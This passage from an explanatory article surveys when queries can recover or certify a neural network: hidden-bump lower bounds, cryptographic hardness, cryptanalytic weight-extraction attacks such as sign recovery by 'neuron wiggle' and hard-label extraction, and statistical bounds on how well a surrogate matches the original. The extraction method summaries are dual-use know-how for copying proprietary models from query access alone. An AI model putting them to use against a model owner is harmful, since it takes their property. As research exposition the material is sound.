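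The theorem is about the worst network in a class and does not show how often ordinary training produces hidden bumps. It also assumes that the tester knows only that the network belongs to the class. A tester who knew that the network was affine would need only d + 1 queries. Under less restrictive assumptions about the weights, a modest number of queries can still recover some networks completely.

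A limit on steepness is another kind of prior knowledge. If the difference between network and surrogate changes by at most s per unit of distance, and every input is within a distance h of a query, then the error anywhere is at most s × h plus the largest error at a query. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) uses this reasoning to bound errors in a surrogate's gradient. It also notes that the steepness limit is rarely available for a trained network, and that certifying h takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

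For images, h is large wherever the tester places the queries. The box of 784-pixel images has a volume of 1, but balls of radius 6.4 around 1.8 × 10^19 queries have a total volume of only about 0.015. Some image is therefore at least 6.4 away from every query. A classifier whose output goes from 0 to 1 between two images 10 apart has an average slope of 0.1 between them. A steepness limit of 0.1 allows an unseen change of 0.64 over a distance of 6.4.

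A hidden bump doesn't even have to be steep in so many dimensions. Let y be a typical random image, and consider a network that outputs

max(0, 7 − (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |x₇₈₄ − y₇₈₄|)/28).

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute this function, and its output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The output is 7 at y and is above zero only where the 784 absolute pixel differences from y add up to less than 196. For a random image, they add up to about 261 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. A sum below 196 is more than 10 standard deviations below that average, so even 1.8 × 10^19 random queries would almost certainly all return zero.

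*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) presents a method that fits a surrogate by reducing its largest error instead of its average error. The method searches for the input with the largest error, adds it to the training data, fits the surrogate again and repeats. This targets the spikes in error that ordinary training leaves. Bemporad also derives bounds on the error over the whole domain and tests the method on problems such as approximating a control system's rules. But a search that relies only on queries can miss a narrow bump, so a guaranteed bound needs extra information about the function, such as a limit on its steepness.

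### Networks with smooth activations

ReLU makes it easy to build a function that is exactly zero outside a small cell, and the problem might be limited to networks that can do this. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) proves a similar limit for networks that use the square of ReLU, but that function can also be exactly zero over a wide range, so the result doesn't rule this out.

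Unlike a ReLU network, a network that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, can't be zero throughout one part of the input space and nonzero in another. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, use this to build bumps whose tails round to zero. In their example, the networks have 15 inputs, 12 layers of up to 45 neurons and coefficients up to 2, and the computer rounds values below 10^-69 to zero. Even 10^71 queries can't guarantee an error below 0.49 for these networks.

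With exact outputs, however, almost any 2P + 1 queries determine the function computed by a tanh network with P weights and biases and a known architecture, as Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*. The networks in the example have at most 21,466 weights and biases, so 42,933 exact outputs would be enough. For ReLU networks, the paper cites a proof that no fixed, finite set of queries can distinguish all the functions that networks with one hidden layer compute, even after excluding networks with redundant neurons.

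The two tanh results are compatible because the first allows for tiny errors and the second does not. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* shows that the worst difference between two networks is at most their largest difference on the queries divided by a constant δ. This holds within any bounded set of networks that stays clear of degenerate cases, such as duplicate neurons. But δ depends on the set and the queries, and can be extremely small. The finite-precision paper proves that, for any method with at most 10^71 queries, there are two networks whose outputs differ by at most 2 × 10^-69 on the queries and by about 0.5 somewhere else. For a set containing such a pair, δ would be at most about 4 × 10^-69. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so agreement on the queries would then guarantee nothing useful.

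### When computing time is the obstacle

The bump argument limits what queries can reveal, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Other results concern networks that a modest number of queries may determine in principle, but that no known method can reconstruct in a reasonable time. These results rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) start from pseudorandom functions. Each has a secret key, without which no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from random ones. ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers can compute some of these functions on strings of bits. To handle ordinary numerical inputs, Chen and colleagues make the network treat the sign of each input as a bit, and output zero if any input is too close to zero for its sign to be read reliably. An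 efficient method that predicted this network's outputs well would also break the pseudorandom function.

The paper concludes that no efficient method can learn all such networks to a small average error, even if it can query any input, assuming that at least one of two standard cryptographic problems, decisional Diffie-Hellman or Learning with Errors, is hard. Unlike the bump argument, this result rules out good average fidelity as well. But someone with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that reproduces the recorded outputs, so the obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of queries.

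Chen and colleagues cite an efficient method that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from chosen queries, but they leave open how many layers make the task hard. Learning from random samples is harder. They show that, under a related assumption called Learning with Rounding, no efficient method exists for networks with two hidden layers. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar result for one hidden layer when the outputs contain a small amount of random noise.

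Restricting inputs to a low-dimensional surface doesn't always make learning easier either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* constructs input distributions on such surfaces for which networks with one hidden layer are still hard to learn from random samples, again under a cryptographic assumption. Like the bumps, these networks and distributions are built to be difficult, and ordinary training may never produce anything similar.

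## When can a modest number of queries recover the whole network?

For many other networks, a modest number of queries is enough to work out all the weights, and therefore the formula in every region, including regions that no query has reached.

For example, a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 192 neurons and generic weights has 2^192 activation regions. But the borders between these regions all lie on 192 hyperplanes, one for each neuron. Each neuron adds the same formula to the output wherever it is active, so it is enough to examine each hyperplane in one place.

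### Reading a neuron from a bend

Suppose we can see only the output of the earlier network, which is the sum of the neurons α, β and γ. We move along the line x₁ = 2 from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 2.

1. Query three inputs close to (2, 0) that do not lie on one line. The outputs give the local formula, 1.4x₁ − 2.6x₂ + 5.4.
2. Do the same close to (2, 2). The local formula there is 1.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4.
3. Find where the two formulas agree, which is at x₂ = 5/3. A query at (2, 5/3) returns 3.87, as both formulas predict, so there is probably only one bend between the two points.
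4. Subtract the first formula from the second. The difference is 3x₂ − 5, which is γ's formula.

Seven queries are enough to find γ's boundary everywhere, including in regions that none of them touched.

The subtraction doesn't determine γ's scale, but the scale doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving its effect on the output changes nothing. It also doesn't determine on which side of the boundary γ is active, because a neuron that outputs max(0, 5 − 3x₂) would bend the output by the same amount in the same place. With one hidden layer, choosing the wrong side changes the output only by an affine function, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, and adding one affine term to the copy corrects this.

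In deeper networks, the side on which a neuron is active matters, because the next layer receives max(0, z) and applies its own ReLU rule to the result. The usual approach is to recover one layer at a time by finding the bends, reading off each neuron's weights up to a common factor, and determining the sign of that factor. Once the first layer is known, anyone can compute its outputs. The boundaries of second-layer neurons bend in the input space, but they are flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the same method works for the second layer.

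Later layers are harder to examine. A small change to the input has no effect on a neuron that is off, so one bend gives only the weights attached to neurons that are on at that point. Finding the remaining weights takes bends from several places. The queries also find bends from different layers mixed together. Repeated ratios between weights identify the current layer, because a neuron in that layer gives the same ratios at each of its bends, while a deeper neuron usually gives different ratios in different places.

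### Cases with a proof

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that exact recovery works for one hidden layer of any width, even if the width is unknown. With d inputs and m hidden neurons, their method needs on the order of

m × log(1/δ) + m × d

queries. The first term is the cost of finding one bend per neuron by repeatedly halving a stretch of a line. The second is the cost of measuring the slopes on both sides of each bend. The number δ describes how far the network is from awkward coincidences, such as two bends that nearly touch or a boundary almost parallel to one of the axes. Adding a tiny random number to each weight makes δ large enough with a probability of at least 1 − 2^−d.

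For 192 neurons and 784 inputs, m × d is 150,528, so the number of queries grows roughly in line with the number of weights. If the outputs and arithmetic are exact, the copy matches the network on every input, which is perfect uniform fidelity.

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) drops the assumption about coincidences. Its method works for any network with one hidden layer, but guarantees only a small average squared error over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and one divided by the permitted error. Neurons that nearly coincide can be impossible to tell apart, so the method looks for a representative of each cluster of such neurons and fits a combination of them to the network's output.

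They also show why exact recovery is impossible at this level of generality. The network

max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w) − max(0, 2x − 2a − w)

has one input and three neurons. Its output is zero except between a and a + w, where it rises to a peak of w/2. A halving search can't find the peak, because the slope is zero at both ends of the line and usually in the middle as well. Without knowing a, finding it takes on the order of 1/w queries, or about a million if w is a millionth. Daniely and Granot's assumptions exclude this network, since they don't allow two pieces of the line to have the same formula.

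For networks with two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough under two further assumptions. The first layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs. The final output must also change whenever a single first-layer output changes, whatever the values of the others. Most choices of weights satisfy this second assumption if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. The digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons falls short of that ratio, so the result may not apply to it.

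Recovery can fail without the second assumption, as in the network with the ring-shaped boundary. Inside the ring, neuron 4 is off and the output is zero, so queries there cannot detect the boundaries of the three first-layer neurons.

### From 620 weights to 1.2 million parameters

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented a method for recovering networks with any number of hidden layers. It needed a polynomial number of queries but, in general, exponential computing time, because it had to try every combination of signs in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists two of the networks the method recovered: one with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters, and one with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 620 parameters.

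Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search for signs with much faster methods, which they tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 parameters.

For most layers they used a method they call the neuron wiggle. It starts at a critical point, an input where the neuron is exactly at its threshold, and moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the neuron's sum the most, then in the opposite direction. One move turns the neuron on, so it passes the change along, while the other turns it off, so it blocks the change. The move that changes the output more is therefore usually the one that turns the neuron on.

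The same move also affects other neurons, which sometimes reverses the result, so the method takes a vote over 200 critical points. In the seventh layer, the vote gave the right sign for 253 of the 256 neurons. The votes for the other three were close, such as 105 to 95, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that testing more critical points would correct these errors.

The table gives their query counts for the signs. For layers 3 to 7, the count is three queries at each of 200 critical points for each of 256 neurons.

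| Hidden layers | Method | Queries per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Solving linear equations | 257 |
| 3 to 7 | Neuron wiggle | 153,600 |
| 8 | Solving linear equations | 266 |

The total is 768,780 queries. The first layer has 256 neurons and the network has more than 256 inputs, so there are at least 2^256 (about 10^77) activation regions, or about 10^71 for every query.

(The same number, 2^256, is also the number of sign combinations that the 2020 method would have had to try in each layer. That was a matter of computing time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that their methods need about 32 minutes for all eight layers on a computer with 256 cores.)

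But recovering the whole network would take more than 768,780 queries. That count leaves out the search for critical points, the checks that small moves stay within one region, and the recovery of the weights themselves. The experiment assumed each neuron's weights were already known up to a common factor and recovered only the signs. Finding those weights for one first-layer neuron takes measurements on both sides of a bend in each of 3,072 directions, which is roughly 6,000 queries per neuron, or 1.6 million for the first layer. Even a total a billion times larger would be negligible beside 2^256, but the 2023 experiment did not show that anyone could recover this network from queries alone.

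Foerster and colleagues later combined the two halves into one attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, it was used on networks with at most 100 neurons in two hidden layers, and finding the weight ratios took most of the time. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that the 2020 method for finding these ratios worked in practice only for very shallow networks. The paper corrects several of that method's weaknesses and claims the first end-to-end recovery in polynomial time, on much deeper networks than before.

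The "polynomial" claim is weaker here than in Daniely and Granot's theorems because the method isn't guaranteed to succeed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues compare it to most attacks on ciphers, which usually work but may fail in unlucky cases. For example, if a neuron almost never switches, the method may not find its bend within the allowed number of queries. The method also needs sharp bends, so it doesn't apply to networks with smooth activations. They leave transformers and text inputs as open problems.

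### How precise the outputs must be

Measuring a slope means comparing outputs at two nearby inputs, so rounding can distort the measurement. In the example with α, β and γ, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 0.001) lowers the output from 8.2 to 8.1974. Rounding to 16-bit numbers changes these outputs to about 8.2031 and 8.1953, which makes the apparent slope −7.8, three times as steep as the true slope of −2.6. A larger step would reduce the effect of rounding but is more likely to cross a boundary.

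Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic was enough to recover the signs in their CIFAR-10 network, but expect that considerably deeper networks may need more precision. They also say that their attack applies unchanged to convolutional networks, which are a special case of fully connected ones. However, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that such methods depend on high precision and on small or simple networks, and that they don't apply to the larger, 16-bit convolutional models it studies.

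More outputs can partly make up for lower numerical precision. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change by multiples of the same weight vector, so a network with ten outputs gives ten noisy measurements of that vector. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combined these measurements without extra queries and recovered the weights more accurately, particularly with 32-bit numbers. Two refinements that use further queries sometimes made the results worse at lower precision, because the test for whether inputs share a region became unreliable.

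### The dispute over recovery from labels alone

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "car". Queries then can't measure slopes directly, but they can still locate the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary is flat inside each region and typically bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary. These bends can be used to recover the network in place of bends in the output.

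Labels cannot completely determine a network's outputs. Adding the same affine function to the scores of all classes, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged. At best, a copy built from labels alone gives the same label as the original on every input.

An earlier method for recovering a network using only its output labels, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, took exponential time and was tested on networks with at most four hidden neurons. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues claimed that a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time are enough. They reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and one of 64.

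Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, challenge the assumption that bends are easy to find for every neuron. In trained, accurate networks they found neurons that stayed in one state through large numbers of queries. A neuron that is always off can be left out because it never affects the output, but one that is always on passes its weighted sum to the next layer, so leaving it out causes errors in every later layer. The number of queries needed to see such neurons switch grew exponentially with depth, so recovery does not always take polynomial time.

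The evidence is mixed on how common these neurons are. In their experiments, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on neurons only before training, though their trained network did have some neurons that were always off.

The 2025 paper also offers a partial solution, which recovers the effect of an always-on neuron from the boundaries of neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same labels as the original network as long as the neuron stays on, but it may be wrong on an unusual input that switches the neuron off. The copy can therefore have almost perfect average fidelity without uniform fidelity.

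According to a later paper by the same researchers, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the sign step in the 2024 tests on trained networks used direct access to the networks' internal states, not queries alone. An updated version of the 2024 paper includes a demonstration that uses only labels, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

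Their own method for finding the signs needs no queries beyond those already made to find the weights. At each bend, two flat pieces of the decision boundary meet, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. The method compares the direction of each piece with the direction of the neuron's weights. Over many bends, the result varies more on the side where the neuron is on. With 50 bends per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, not counting neurons that were always on or always off. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another statistical method for the same step.

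Ito and colleagues then ran every step from labels alone, on networks with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They recovered all the neurons except those that were always or almost always off. Each copy agreed with its original on over 98% of 100,000 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

This appears to be the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels, but the networks had only 64 or 96 hidden neurons, compared with 832 in the 2024 experiment. The recovered neurons are better evidence that the method works than the 98% figure, which is average fidelity on random noise, where even a model that always gives the same label can score well. At just over 98% agreement, a copy and its original can still differ on almost 2,000 inputs.

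Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, show that a surrogate can closely match a network's predictions without fully recovering the network. They adapted the 2024 code and state that several steps read gradients, hidden activations and true weights. When they stopped the sign step from reading true weights, the signs became less accurate, but the final predictions still agreed closely. Agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9% on two small artificial networks. On two CIFAR-10 networks it was only 56.40% and 58.29%, even with the privileged access in earlier steps.

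### When the architecture is unknown

Most of these methods assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each. From the widths, the attacker knows how many neurons to look for in each layer, and so how many of the repeated weight ratios to keep.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover a network's architecture and weights from its raw numerical outputs. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, then three, and attempt part of the recovery for each guess. If a layer has 16 neurons and the guess is 20, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in four zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. If the guess is too low, a test used to settle the signs fails in a recognizable way. To tell when they have reached the last hidden layer, they check whether each neuron's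 effect on the output is the same at all of its bends.

Shen and colleagues report end-to-end recovery of a wide range of networks, including some with layers wider than the preceding ones. To their knowledge, this is the first practical demonstration on deep networks of unknown architecture. Their method still assumes that the network is fully connected and uses ReLU.

### Why the lower bound still holds

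The number of parameters does not determine whether recovery is feasible. Berner and colleagues' example with 15 inputs and 7 layers requires about 10^160 queries, although each network in it has at most 11,116 weights and biases. The CIFAR-10 network has over a hundred times as many parameters, yet fewer than a million queries were enough to determine its signs.

To recover the network, queries must be able to find the boundaries between its linear regions. A hidden bump's second-layer neuron is off outside a small cell, so nothing from the first layer reaches the output there. Daniely and Granot exclude this case by requiring the output to respond to every first-layer neuron. Requiring generic weights would not exclude it, because the bump remains after small random changes to its weights.

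It also matters where queries are allowed. Choose a 784-pixel image in which every pixel is either 0 or 1, and let a single neuron output

max(0, 1/2 − s),

where s is the sum of the absolute pixel differences from that image. Inside the box of valid images, s is an affine function, so one neuron can compute it. The output is zero everywhere in the box except close to one of its 2^784 corners, and no realistic number of queries inside the box would find the right corner. But the neuron's boundary is a complete hyperplane that extends beyond the box, and almost every straight line crosses it once. Someone who can also query impossible images, with pixel values far below 0 or above 1, can find it easily. The recovery methods of Daniely and Granot, Canales-Martínez and colleagues, and Ito and colleagues all assume that any input is allowed.

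Knowing the network's architecture also helps. If a network has one hidden layer of 192 neurons and someone has correctly recovered 192 distinct ones, no neuron is left to produce an undetected bump. If the width is neither known in advance nor recovered, the network may have more bends even when the queries find none.

The polynomial-time claims for deep networks must also rely on assumptions about the weights, unless the cryptography behind the earlier networks with secret keys fails.

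### What recovery means for a tree or rule list

A successful recovery produces another ReLU network with the same regions and formulas as the original, though its neurons may be ordered and scaled differently. This copy is no easier to read than the original. A tree fitted to a perfect copy has the same errors whether it is compared with the copy or the original.

The tree itself can rarely match the network exactly. Suppose the tree splits on one input at a time and has its own affine formula in each leaf. Each leaf covers a connected set of inputs, so in an exact match every leaf must lie within one linear region. The tree therefore needs at least as many leaves as the network has linear regions, which for the CIFAR-10 network is probably on the order of 2^256 or more. Even a network with few regions can be impossible to match exactly. The single neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) has two regions,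 but the border between them is diagonal, and no finite number of splits on x₁ or x₂ reproduces it exactly.

The copy can still be useful to someone who previously had only query access. They can run it as often as their hardware allows, which for the CIFAR-10 network is about 10^15 times a year on one accelerator, under the same assumptions as before. They can also analyse its weights directly. Someone who already has the original weights gains nothing from recovering them.

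## What does agreement on a sample prove about a surrogate?

Someone who cannot recover a network can still run it and a surrogate on a random sample of inputs and count how often the two disagree. From this count, one can bound the overall rate of disagreement, but cannot tell whether the two agree on any particular untested input.

### From a clean sample to a disagreement rate

Suppose the surrogate and the network disagree with probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. (For numerical outputs, disagreement can mean a difference larger than a chosen tolerance.) They agree on all n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, this probability would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. So if they agree on n fresh inputs, we can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 3/n.

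If a surrogate agrees with the original network on all of 10,000 random queries, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million queries without a disagreement, which would cost $300 at the assumed price of a hundredth of a cent each. For 99.9% confidence, the same bound takes 6.9 million queries.

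This calculation does not depend on the number of input variables or the number of regions. Each query is like a toss of a biased coin, so the calculation is the same for a network with 13 regions as for one with 2^256.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is. If someone tests 100 surrogates with 10,000 queries each, and every surrogate disagrees with its network on exactly 0.03% of inputs, about five will show no disagreement.

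The bound also limits only how often the surrogate is wrong, not by how much. In the earlier example with the ring-shaped boundary, the all-zero surrogate had an error of 18 at a corner containing 0.1% of the inputs. A test with 1,000 queries misses that corner 37% of the time, and a test with 3,000 misses it 5% of the time. Even if the surrogate matches the network on all 3,000 queries and we conclude that it is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, its error on those inputs could be any size.

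### When some queries disagree

If the test does find disagreements, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. It applies to any average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives, with 95% confidence,

true rate ≤ measured rate + 1.22/√n.

The margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 queries and 0.4 for 100,000. The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered from labels agreed with the originals on just over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, so their disagreement rate on that distribution, with the margin included, is below about 2.4%.

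Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper limit on the disagreement rate when disagreements are rare. If 10 of 10,000 queries disagree, the limit is 1.3%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.17%. Shrinking the Hoeffding margin to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion queries instead of 3 million.

Its advantage is that it also works for the average size of an error, provided no error can exceed a known limit M. The margin is then M times as large. For the all-zero surrogate on the earlier square, M is 18, so 10,000 queries leave a margin of 0.22. If the errors have no limit, no sample can bound their average. An error of a trillion on one input in a billion adds 1,000 to the average, and the test will almost certainly miss it.

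### Why the inputs used for fitting do not count

A surrogate could store the network's outputs for 10,000 inputs and return wrong outputs for all others. It would agree with the network on all 10,000, but its true disagreement rate p could still be close to 100%. The calculation above doesn't apply because it requires p to be fixed before the inputs are drawn, and here p depends on the inputs used to build the surrogate.

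Choosing among surrogates causes a milder version of the same problem. If someone tests 100 surrogates on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that agreed on all of them, each of the 100 had a chance to pass by luck. Allowing for this adds the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, to the 3, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.076%.

Fitting a decision tree also means choosing from a set of candidates, but a much larger one. A tree of depth 3 has 7 splits and 8 leaves. If each split uses one of 10 input variables and one of 100 thresholds fixed in advance, and each leaf has one of two labels, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such trees. If one of them matches the network on all 10,000 fitting inputs, the same correction gives a bound of 0.57%, about 19 times the bound for fresh inputs. For trees of depth 10 the bound is 78%, which is almost useless. For the same bound, testing the tree on fresh inputs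 takes far fewer queries than relying on this correction.

The network's own training data are a poor test set too, even if the surrogate never used them. Training fitted the network to those inputs, so it may behave differently on them than on new inputs from the same source.

### What happens when the distribution changes

These guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Suppose a network has 784 independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its surrogate disagrees with it 0.03% of the time. If the mean of every input then rises to 0.1, the change in any one input would be hard to notice, but disagreements could become much more common.

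The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, shows what agreement on a sample proves about a surrogate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the version for shifted normal distributions.

1. Compare how likely each input is before and after the shift. The ratio of the new probability density to the old one is e^(0.1s − 3.92), where s is the sum of the 784 input values. It depends only on s and grows with s.
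2. The worst possible disagreement set therefore consists of the inputs with the largest sums. Any other set with the same original probability includes inputs that gain less from the shift.
3. Before the shift, s has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √784 = 28. It exceeds 96.1, or 3.43 standard deviations, with probability 0.03%.
4. After the shift, s has a mean of 78.4 and the same standard deviation. The threshold of 96.1 is now only 0.63 standard deviations above the mean, and s exceeds it with probability 26%.

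If the disagreement set had probability p and the mean moves by a distance D, the set's new probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + D), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving each of d inputs by 0.1 gives D = 0.1 × √d. The original guarantee doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but when there are many, even a small shift in each can make it fail.

| Number of inputs, each shifted by 0.1 | Highest possible disagreement rate after the shift, starting from 0.03% |
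|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.75% |
| 784 | 26% |
| 3,072 | 98% |

With more clean queries, the worst case for 784 inputs falls to 2.5% at 3 million queries and would fall to 1% at about 20 million.

The 26% is a worst case, reached only if the surrogate fails on exactly the inputs with the largest sums. If the means fell by 0.1 instead, disagreements on that same set would almost vanish. If the surrogate failed beyond a flat boundary facing in a random direction, the shift would typically change the rate to between 0.02% and 0.04%. The worst-case formula can't distinguish these cases because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the original probability is the only information about the function that it uses.

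*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) similarly argues that two shifts of equal size can have opposite effects on a classifier's accuracy, depending on whether they move inputs into or out of the region where it makes mistakes. The paper measures the size of a shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Total variation limits how much accuracy can change, but the actual change on benchmark data is rarely close to that limit. For the shift of 0.1 in 784 inputs, the total variation is 84%, so this limit is even looser than 26%.

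If a shift in the input distribution makes no kind of input more than k times as common, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of k. Suppose night-time photographs go from 5% to 20% of a classifier's inputs, while the mix of photographs within the night-time and daytime groups stays the same. A disagreement rate of 0.03% can then rise to at most 0.12%. But if a tenth of the new inputs are of a kind that never occurred in the test distribution, the surrogate could disagree with the original model on all of them.

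*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) guarantees a model's accuracy under small shifts by adding random noise to every input before running the model. Nearby inputs then have overlapping distributions of noisy versions, so moving the inputs slightly can't change the average result much. The same argument would work for a network and a surrogate that both run on noisy inputs. If the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 1 and the shift moves inputs by a distance of 0.1 on average, the disagreement rate rises by at most 4 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the noisy versions of both models, and the originals may disagree more often.

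### Simplified models outside their training distribution

Experiments can measure how much agreement is lost in practice. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified parts of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and compared each simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar data.

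Their first task was to predict closing brackets in strings such as "[[]()]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The transformers had two layers and trained on 200,000 strings. In each layer, an attention head decides which earlier brackets are relevant by comparing a vector for the current position (the query, in a different sense from the one used so far) with a vector for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

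- keeping only the few directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings varied most;
- sorting those keys and queries into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster;
- making the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, which doesn't depend on any data.

With 4 of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Each test set had 20,000 strings, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation.

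On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with 8 dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. The third simplification closely matched the original on every other test set, including new bracket patterns, but was slightly more accurate than the original at new depths. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original copes with deep nesting. Its results also show that passing one test on unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee passing another.

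The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on about 200,000 Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise copying. When the next word had already occurred in the function, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. These figures count only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

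Agreement doesn't always drop on unfamiliar data. It didn't visibly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, or in one of two tests on a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. When it does drop, Friedman and colleagues suggest, the simplification may have kept the features that vary most in the training data and lost weaker ones that matter elsewhere. Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying many at once might have larger effects.

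### Why trained copies fail to match

Agreement can also be poor on familiar data. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect match was possible.

On MNIST, a student trained with enough extra images of handwritten characters chose the same label as the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 artificial images to the student's training data.

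They considered two explanations. The student might have seen too few of the teacher's outputs to determine the right function, or training might have failed to find that function. Their experiments point mainly to the second:

- With the 50,000 artificial images, the student matched the teacher on only 95% of the images it was training on. With heavy distortions of the images, this fell to 60%.
- In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to only 83%.
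- When they started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting 25% of the way there was not enough.

These results make it harder to argue that a surrogate will match a network if it has enough capacity and data. Training students on noise or unrelated images lowered agreement on ordinary test images, so adding unusual inputs to make a surrogate faithful more widely may make it less faithful on ordinary ones.

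*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students with the teacher's architecture always fell short of 100% agreement.

Agreement scores need a baseline, because two models can agree by both being right. If one model is 95% accurate and another is 75% accurate, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained to imitate the other. As a baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

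Similar accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. According to *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), several well-known surrogate methods retrain the surrogate until it performs about as well as the original, "thereby guaranteeing fidelity". The paper adds that such a surrogate may reason differently from the original. It may also give different outputs, since two models that are each 90% accurate may disagree on up to 20% of inputs. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely student models agreed with their teachers and how well they performed.

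### Recent tests on changed inputs

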